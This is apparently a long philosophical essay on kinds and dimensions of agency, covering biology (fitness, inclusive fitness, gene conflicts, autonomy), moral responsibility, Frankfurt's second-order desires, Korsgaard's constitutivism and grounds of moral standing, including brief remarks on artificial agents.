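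The ladder has no exceptions largely because Tomasello builds each type on the one before and follows a single line of descent. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that he begins with reptiles, although many fish and invertebrates behave in sophisticated ways, and that he neglects the agent as a living organism, which any psychological agent has to be. The objection about fish may be unfair, since he uses lizards only to represent early vertebrates. The objection about invertebrates is stronger, because a bumblebee that improves on another bee's way of moving a ball has no obvious place in a sequence that runs from lizards through mammals to apes. Firms and booking systems fit even less well, because they might have the abilities of a later stage without those of an earlier one.

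### Van Lier's four strategies

The fourfold scheme that the philosopher Maud van Lier (2023) proposes in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* sounds like a rival to Okasha's, but it contains four ways of studying agents and no list of kinds. She takes three of them from the philosopher Matti Sarkia and adds the last herself:

- *Gricean modelling* builds up an agent from simple parts. Paul Grice imagined a series of creatures in ever harder living conditions, and gave each one only the abilities it needed to survive there.
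- *Analogical modelling* compares a doubtful case with a familiar one, such as an automated laboratory with a firm.
- *Theoretical modelling* starts from general conditions that any agent must meet, such as the ones that List and Pettit apply to groups.
- *Conceptual modelling* compares what people in different fields mean by the word "agent".

These strategies can give different answers about the same system. Van Lier describes self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm designs an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the algorithm uses the result to design the next one. By List and Pettit's conditions, the algorithm alone isn't an agent because it can't intervene in the world, but the laboratory as a whole could be. She expects many people to find it too generous to count the laboratory as an agent. Someone who started with simple machines and added one ability at a time might place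 the laboratory low on a scale of agency instead of deciding whether it is an agent.

The strategies also show how much a scale of agency depends on its purpose. Van Lier cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who distinguished four levels of artificial agency to work out who is responsible when an automated system harms someone. His top two levels therefore differ in whether a supervisor can still stop the machine.

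She is more interested in machines that do science, so she outlines a different scale. A "juvenile" scientist learns the regularities of its environment by trial and error, a "hypothesizing" one develops hypotheses alone, a "collaborating" one compares its work with that of others, and a "contributing" one adds something that the scientific community accepts.

But van Lier says that the hypothesizing and contributing scientists make contributions of their own, while the juvenile and collaborating ones do not. So by her description, a scientist who moves from hypothesizing to collaborating gains a community but loses their own contribution. A numbered list of levels can obscure this kind of trade-off, much as Okasha's rough hierarchy obscures people who have beliefs and desires but choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

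Okasha's own method is closest to conceptual modelling, since he collects meanings of "agent" from different fields. This helps explain why the economic notion fits the scale so badly. Economists wanted to predict choices without studying the chooser's internal workings, and had no reason to define a stage between thermostats and people.

### Kinds or dimensions?

If sorting agents into kinds doesn't put them in a neat order, one alternative is to measure them on a single graded scale. *Mind Everywhere* defines an agent as a system that can promote its goals, whether it is a cell, a person or a social group. It defines intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means, and treats it as a matter of degree. A graded scale draws attention to what a cell and a person have in common, but it also makes it easy to overlook the point, if there is one, at which a creature begins to represent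 its goals.

Another approach is to use several scales at once. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper from August 2026, recommends treating agency as a set of dimensions, each of which can be more or less developed, instead of looking for one correct definition. Crook lists eight: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity (reflecting on one's goals and reasons), structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence.

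His main example is a video recommender that has learned to maximise the time people spend watching. It scores high on goal-directedness and structural coherence, fairly high on learning and flexibility, and very low on embodiment and reflexivity. These scores are rough estimates, but a single ranking would hide the difference between the traits that make an agent hard to deal with, such as flexibility and learning, and those that help people recognise one, such as a body and self-propelled movement. We may not notice that a list of videos is adapting to us, whereas we notice a growling dog at once and change our route.

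Dimensions can also separate consistency from other abilities. *Agency from a causal perspective* includes coherence among its eight dimensions, and this depends on how similar a system's goal is from one decision to another. According to the article, more intelligence doesn't necessarily bring more coherence, which fits the comparison between worms and students.

However, researchers have not agreed on a list of dimensions. Crook made his by collecting properties from several disciplines and merging those that overlapped, and he calls the result far from perfect. Dung has only five dimensions, and treats goal-directedness as a condition for the other four. He considers a robot that moves without anyone's help but picks all its movements at random. He doesn't count it as an agent because it has no goals, whereas Okasha would count it as a minimal agent.

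Dung also says that one system is more of an agent than another exactly when it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. An ordinary adult is therefore more of an agent than a bacterium. But Dung says that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, lacks efficacy, the ability to affect the world without help. Bacteria have a little of it. She is therefore not more of an agent than a bacterium by his definition, though she far surpasses it in planning and in acting for reasons.

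It may be better to conclude from this that "more of an agent" is seldom a useful phrase, and to say what she can and can't do. Some people will instead take this as an objection to the rule.

We still need some distinctions of kind. Researchers can measure how persistently a bacterium swims towards a chemical or how close a shopper's choices come to perfect consistency, and these are clearly matters of degree. But if we gave a rat that presses a lever a score of 0.6 for intentionality, we wouldn't know whether it had a crude belief about the lever or only a very strong habit.

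## Which notion do biology and ethics need?

Biologists and moral philosophers use the notion of agency for different purposes. A biologist may want to know what distinguishes an organism from an organ such as the liver, while a moral philosopher wants to know whom we can blame and whom we can wrong.

### Two reasons to call an organism an agent

The word "agent" is unlikely to appear in the index of a biology textbook. Okasha asks why philosophers of biology want to use the word and finds two motives.

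One motive for calling organisms agents is to say what is distinctive about them. Organisms learn, choose and act, while tissues, ecosystems and species mostly don't, and the word "agent" may capture this difference. Some people with this motive also think biologists have concentrated on genes and neglected organisms.

The other motive is to explain evolved behaviour by treating organisms as if they were choosing. We might say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste milk on it. The rat may not know this, but the description is still useful if it leads us to the evolutionary explanation that females who did this left more surviving young.

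Someone with the first motive claims that organisms really are agents because of what they do now, so a bacterium that chemists had built from scratch would be just as much an agent. Someone with the second motive needs just a useful comparison, which works only for things with a history of natural selection.

For the first purpose, Okasha thinks the AI notion comes closest. The minimal notion is too weak, since hearts and mitochondria satisfy it, and the intentional notion excludes most organisms. The economic notion is unsuitable because it concerns how well an organism's choices fit together, whereas people who call organisms agents are usually impressed by how they adjust to their surroundings. For the second purpose, he recommends the intentional notion when we explain the rat's behaviour by what she "knows" and "wants", as Dennett does, and the economic notion when we treat her as maximising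 something.

But even the AI notion doesn't set organisms apart, because single cells and the immune system satisfy it too. Okasha concludes that none of the four notions captures *autonomy*, which he thinks distinguishes organisms from other flexible, goal-directed systems.

### Autonomy

In *What Is Agency?* (2024), Louis Virenque and Matteo Mossio try to supply what is missing. They belong to a school of biologists and philosophers who define an autonomous system, roughly, as one whose parts maintain one another. For example, the heart pushes blood through the vessels, and the vessels carry oxygen to the heart. Each part shapes a process that another part depends on, and the network lasts only as long as it keeps working.

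An agent is then a system that adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help it continue to exist, much as Barandiaran and colleagues define it. A bacterium qualifies when it swims towards food, but a thermostat doesn't, because its effects on the room don't make or repair it. A heart doesn't qualify either, because it helps to maintain a network much larger than itself.

This account gives organisms a goal without appealing to minds, designers or ancestors, but it fits some behaviour badly. A male *Antechinus* that mates until it dies isn't maintaining itself. We could say that it maintains its lineage, but then the lineage would be the agent, and the theory was meant to explain what is special about organisms. The account also makes it hard to say where an organism ends. A cow can't live on grass without its gut microbes, so the network of parts that sustain one another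 seems to include them too.

### Fitness as utility

The biologist Alan Grafen has developed the comparison with the economist's agent most fully. He treats an organism as choosing its traits from a feasible set so as to maximise some measure of fitness. In this model, a bird that can lay between three and six eggs chooses the number that maximises its fitness, given that chicks in larger broods get less food.

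| Eggs laid | Share of chicks that survive | Surviving chicks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 40% | 2.4 |

If natural selection has had time to work and nothing has interfered, we expect most birds to lay four eggs, as if they had seen the table and picked the best row.

Biologists can measure fitness independently of an animal's choices, but a behaviourist economist works out Ann's utilities from what she chooses. On the economist's view, Ann can be inconsistent, but she can't consistently choose the wrong fruit. A biologist can count the surviving chicks and may discover that a bird that lays six eggs every year is consistently doing badly.

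Biologists sometimes need to count more than an animal's own offspring. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more, it loses if only its own offspring count. But full siblings share half their genes, in the relevant sense, so William Hamilton proposed in 1964 counting the sister's extra offspring at half value. The sacrifice then brings a gain of 1.5 for a loss of 1. Many biologists therefore describe animals as if they were trying to maximise this broader quantity, called *inclusive fitness*.

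Wilson lists risky choice among the cases where Okasha thinks adaptation and rationality seem to diverge. Suppose the insects of some species live for one year, and good and bad years are equally common and affect them all alike. A bold type leaves 4 surviving offspring in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, for an average of 2.25, while a cautious type always leaves 1.5. Over one good year and one bad year, the bold type multiplies by 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the cautious type by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The cautious type will therefore take over, even though an agent maximizing its average number of offspring would be bold.

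We can keep the analogy by using the logarithm of the number of offspring as the utility. The cautious type then scores 0.41 and the bold type 0.35. So we may be able to describe an organism as "trying" to maximise something, but we can't say what until we know how selection works in the particular case.

Okasha finds no theoretical guarantee that natural selection maximises fitness, and concludes that biologists have to show case by case that organisms are well adapted. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, the evolutionary biologist Gardner (2019) replies that this overlooks how biologists use the concept of an agent. To say that a trait has an optimum, we must have in mind an agent with a goal, but we needn't think that the trait has reached the optimum. For example, we could predict that birds will lay more eggs in woods with more caterpillars, and test this even if birds everywhere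 lay slightly more than the optimal number.

Gardner thinks the mathematical theory is valuable mainly because it lets us identify the agent and its goal. He also points out that people solve many logical problems more easily when the problems concern agents with goals. These are good reasons to treat organisms *as if* they were agents, but they don't show that organisms are agents, any more than using fractions in models of rabbit populations shows that there are fractional rabbits, to adapt Gardner's example.

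### Unity of purpose

Okasha thinks we can treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. He calls this condition *unity of purpose*. Genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the organism are the main threat to this unity.

Some plants that would normally produce both seeds and pollen carry mitochondrial genes that stop them making pollen. Plants usually inherit mitochondria only through the seed parent, so making pollen doesn't help these genes spread. Suppose an ordinary plant bears 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. A plant with these genes makes no pollen but uses the saved resources to bear 110 seeds.

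| | Ordinary plant | Sterile plant |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds borne | 100 | 110 |
| Seeds fathered | 100 | 0 |
| Copies of a mitochondrial gene passed on | 100 | 110 |
| Copies of a gene in the nucleus passed on | 100 | 55 |

A nuclear gene has an even chance of entering each seed the plant bears or fathers, so it loses nearly half its copies when the pollen fails. Okasha says we can think of male sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes, but not of the plant.

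Wilson doubts that the evidence requires this move. We could say that the plant *tolerates* sterility, as a person may put up with a bad habit. Human agency survives much inner conflict and breaks down only in extreme cases, so Wilson suggests that unity of purpose comes in degrees for organisms too. If so, it is less clear when we should treat the plant's genes, rather than the plant, as agents.

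He gives the example of red fire ants, in which some workers behead queens that have two copies of one variant of a gene called *Gp-9*. The workers carry a different combination of variants and probably recognise the queens by smell. We could say that the workers' variant is eliminating its rival, but we could also say that the workers are killing queens unlike themselves, since it is whole ants that detect and attack queens.

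The plant example suggests a way to choose between such descriptions. We have a reason to speak of a gene's goal when a trait helps that gene spread but causes the organism's other genes to leave fewer copies. For the ants, we would have to find out how the killings affect the workers' other genes. This test would be better than choosing whichever description sounds more natural, though it wouldn't give a sharp boundary.

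Gardner agrees that genes can be agents but disputes what "a gene" is. Biologists say that the genes a child inherits from its father and those it inherits from its mother have different interests. A gene from the father may do better by extracting more from the mother, because her later children may have another father. But the same variant can come from the father in one child and from the mother in another. Gardner concludes that the agent must be a particular piece of DNA, not the variant that many bodies share. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (2022) observes that specialists who study these conflicts differ in how comfortable they are describing genes this way.

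### Does agency explain anything?

Some biologists treat agency as more than a useful comparison. In 2022 Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh argued that it can help explain what a focus on genes leaves unexplained about how organisms develop, what they inherit and where new traits come from. By agency they mean, roughly, an organism's capacity to help maintain itself by regulating its structures and activities in response to its circumstances. Genetically identical plants, for example, may grow broad, thin leaves in shade and smaller, thicker ones in the sun. Walsh had already gone further in a book. Its central claim, according to *Forces, friction and fractionation* (Buskell and Currie 2017), is that the biological world is at base about organisms, which we should understand as having purposes.

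DiFrisco and Gawne reply in *Biological agency* (2025) that natural selection and complex feedback already explain everything that agency is meant to explain. They object to the idea that organisms have a capacity for self-determined, goal-directed activity that neither selection nor underlying mechanisms can explain. They don't object to the AI notion of agency or the economic one.

Biologists explain how a cut heals by the signals that control clotting, inflammation and cell division, and they explain by natural selection why these signals usually have useful effects. Saying that the organism has the goal of healing doesn't explain how healing works or why it sometimes goes wrong. Biologists can explain the leaves in the same way, by including the light in the mechanism.

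DiFrisco and Gawne also ask how we could test the claim that an organism *as a whole* causes something. A small group of brain cells largely controls the daily rhythms of mammals, and researchers can discover this by interfering with those cells. But nobody can interfere with the whole animal without also interfering with its parts. Switching between behaviours isn't enough to support the claim either, because even a heated layer of liquid can switch between patterns of flow. The same objection applies to *E. coli*, which turns on different genes when it runs out of glucose and has to digest lactose, even though we could call that switch a decision.

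In an undated manuscript, *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that it is a category error to treat agency as a rival explanation rather than a phenomenon for biologists to explain. Nobody would abandon the concept of photosynthesis because we can describe each of its chemical steps. Selection may have given hares the capacity to escape foxes, but this doesn't tell us how a hare decides when to turn. Ball hopes a theory of agency will explain how organisms in general combine information about their surroundings and their own condition, and how they choose between conflicting goals.

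Treating agency as a phenomenon to be explained answers the charge that it must be something mysterious. But it also means that agency can't fill the gaps in other explanations. And it is not yet clear that agency works in much the same way wherever it occurs, as photosynthesis does in all green plants. Okasha's doubts about how much goal-directed processes have in common apply here too.

One of Ball's examples shows the danger of grouping different processes together. He says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues its prey just as a fox pursues a hare, though by simpler feedback between sensing and movement. But phages can't propel themselves, and drift until they bump into a bacterium. A white blood cell crawling after a bacterium would have been a much better example.

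DiFrisco and Gawne think people make this kind of mistake because they readily see intentions that aren't there. They cite a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, whose viewers described moving triangles and a circle as chasing or helping one another. Ball replies that the viewers were right to detect agency but attributed it to the shapes instead of the film-makers, who had designed the movements to tell a story. That explanation fits the film but not a drifting virus, whose path nobody designed.

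DiFrisco and Gawne go too far when they say that we can test claims about an organism's goals, apart from those that selection explains, only if the organism can tell us about its mental states. Rats can't do this, yet the devaluation experiments provide evidence that a particular rat is pressing a lever for a particular food. But this evidence doesn't support attributing goals to ferns, because it depends on the rat's ability to learn about an outcome and its value separately.

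The dispute was still open when Ball surveyed it in *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026). Sultan told him that her account involves nothing beyond physical processes and that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood it. Okasha said that "agency" often seems to be only a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability of organisms to vary their responses. Ball conceded that nobody yet has a theory of agency that could guide research. Henry Potter, who works on such a theory with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, thought the best way forward was to find ways to measure different dimensions of agency.

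Svensson (2026), in *Agency in evolutionary biology*, sides with DiFrisco and Gawne and complains that Ball still treats agency as something that evolutionary theory can't explain even in principle. This is unfair to Ball, whose manuscript says that agency arises from mechanisms that evolved by natural selection. Svensson's objection to Sultan and colleagues is more serious. They wrote that attempts to explain complex new traits by one beneficial mutation at a time have failed, and he finds this passage particularly problematic.

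In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a more moderate view. They say that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest how something might work, but may leave things out. That supports the second of Okasha's motives better than the first. So far, there is a much stronger case that agency is a useful way of thinking about evolved behaviour than that all living things are agents.

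### The cat, the child and responsibility

In *A Hermeneutical Back-and-Forth Between Different Approaches to Agency*, Stankozi notes that people who start from humans tend to set a very high bar for agency, while those who start from bacteria set a very low one. A high bar is less of a problem in ethics, where we want to know who is responsible for their actions.

Intentional action isn't enough for responsibility. O'Brien describes a cat that a dog frightens away from a pigeon, and a child who leaves a friend's apple alone. Both may be intentional agents, but if they had gone ahead, we would blame only the child.

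O'Brien asks us to suppose that the friend's frown makes the child hesitate, and that her hesitation isn't just a trained response to frowns. The child considers what to do before she decides, and can see herself as open to criticism. The cat's fear directly causes it to retreat, without any judgement that chasing the pigeon would be a mistake.

O'Brien turns the contrast into two possible conditions. An agent meets *Reasons* if it can recognise and respond to reasons as reasons, and *Decision* if it can choose between courses of action that seem open to it.

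We could look for evidence of the first condition by varying whose apple it is and whether anyone is watching. If the friend frowns even though the apple belongs to the child, a child who responds only to frowns will still stop, while one who cares whose apple it is may object. A child who cares may also leave her friend's apple alone when nobody is watching.

Someone can meet both conditions and still not be to blame. A cashier who hands over the money at gunpoint recognises a reason and makes a decision, but we don't blame her. *Reasons* may also require too much. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't do it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being, even though he would not describe this as a reason. If Arpaly is right, someone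 can respond to a moral reason without judging that it is one.

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) says that a moral agent must have intentional states, respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. Moral philosophers usually use "autonomous" to mean governing oneself by one's own values, so a bacterium that is autonomous in Mossio's sense would not qualify. Gudmunsen argues that artificial systems normally fail because they can't both respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous. A machine that relies on somebody else's moral judgements may give good answers without being responsible for them.

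### Wanting to want something

Frankfurt proposed a more precise account of this kind of self-government in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Many animals want things, but people also have *second-order desires*, which are desires about their desires. Someone may want to want to exercise. Frankfurt puts the most weight on *second-order volitions*, which are desires that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves the person to act.

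Frankfurt compares two drug addicts whose craving is equally strong. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stop, but always gives in to the craving. The other has no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls the second addict a *wanton*, and says that animals and very young children are wantons too. Only the unwilling addict can feel that a force other than his own will moves him to take the drug.

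None of the four notions distinguishes the two addicts. Both take the drug whenever they can, so an economist would give them the same utility function, and both take it intentionally, because they want it and know how to get it. The difference is in what the unwilling addict thinks of his own desire.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire. If we can ask whether a craving is really the addict's own, we can ask the same about his wish to be rid of it, and appealing to a third-order desire would only postpone the question. Watson thought that a person's values, rather than his higher-order desires, determine which desires are really his own. On either view, a self-governing agent needs some standard for judging its desires, as well as desires that cause its behaviour.

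### Do moral norms bind every agent?

Some philosophers hope to derive morality from agency itself. If being an agent committed us to moral norms, nobody who acts could reject them. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard compares action with building a house. A house is supposed to give shelter, so a leaking roof makes it a bad house by a standard that comes from what houses are. She thinks action also has its own standard, because it is supposed to make the agent into a unified whole that can be the author of what she does.

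Korsgaard argues roughly as follows. A person who notices that she wants something can step back and ask whether to act on the desire, and she needs a principle to answer. If she followed a different impulse each time, there would be only a series of impulses and nobody who chose between them. So she has to act on principles that she could apply to every relevantly similar case. Following Kant, Korsgaard argues that this eventually commits the person to principles that everyone could share.

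The first step excludes most agents. A thermostat can't step back from anything, and a rat probably can't ask whether its desire for food is a good reason to press the lever. Korsgaard counts other animals as agents but thinks instinct supplies their principles. Meeting the economic notion isn't enough either, because a ruthless man who always puts his own profit first may have perfectly consistent preferences. The claim that morality binds every agent is therefore plausible only if "agent" means something like a self-conscious being that chooses its own principles.

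Even then, the last step is doubtful. G. A. Cohen challenged an earlier version of her argument with the example of a Mafia boss who lives by a strict code of loyalty and revenge. The boss has principles and a definite idea of who he is, but they require him to do terrible things.

David Enoch raised a more general objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Even if Korsgaard is right about what it takes to be an agent, someone could be happy to be a "shmagent", who does much the same things as an agent but doesn't aim at whatever agency requires. Similarly, chess players have to try to checkmate their opponents, but this gives us no reason to try unless we have a reason to play chess.

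The usual reply is that we can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents. Ferrero, for example, argues that anyone who asks why he should be an agent is already deliberating, and so exercising the capacity he is questioning. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give us a reason to play it well.

The choice of notion makes the difficulty worse. Probably only intentional agents can ask for reasons, but intentional agency alone doesn't commit anyone to morality. If we add enough to the definition to produce moral norms, we can no longer assume that everyone who asks for reasons, including the Mafia boss, is an agent of that kind.

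### Who can be wronged?

Something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. A neighbour's window has no moral standing, because smashing it is wrong only because of what this does to the neighbour. Philosophers have proposed several grounds of standing that involve agency. Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism deserves respect because it pursues its own good in its own way. Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that rights belong to "subjects of a life", which have beliefs and desires, act to get what they want and also have feelings. Kant based the dignity of persons on their capacity for morality.

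The weaker notions of agency are too broad to be the basis for moral standing. If minimal agency were enough, a garage door would have standing. If flexible pursuit of a goal were enough, someone who opened a window on a cold day would have to consider the thermostat's interests, which would be hard to identify because its behaviour fits several goals equally well. Taylor avoids this by restricting standing to living things, but he has to explain why it isn't seriously wrong to kill bacteria by washing our hands. He can appeal to self-defence, though many people will feel that killing bacteria needs no excuse.

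The economic notion is connected to welfare, because economists often measure how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer. But satisfying a preference seems to matter only if something more underlies it, such as a desire or a feeling. The machine that always picks an apple over a banana has preferences in the behaviourist's sense, yet nobody has an obligation to give it an apple.

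Intentional agency is a more serious candidate. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) treats consciousness and "robust agency" as two possible routes to moral standing. The most basic kind of robust agency it describes is the ability to pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions, and more demanding kinds add reflection on these states. We can test this proposal by imagining an intentional agent that feels nothing. If we frustrate its plans, it won't suffer or be disappointed. Some philosophers think we have still set back its interests, while others think nothing bad has happened to anyone.

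Demanding notions have the opposite fault of excluding some beings we can wrong. A newborn baby can't weigh reasons or endorse its desires, and may not yet have any plans, but we can still wrong it. The obvious explanation is that it can feel pain, which none of Okasha's four notions requires.

It is therefore possible to have responsibility or moral standing without the other. A baby has standing but isn't responsible for anything. List and Pettit argue that a firm can be responsible for what it does, because it can consider reasons and act on its judgements. But a firm may not have standing, since it is hard to see who would be wronged if its owners, staff and customers all agreed to close it down.
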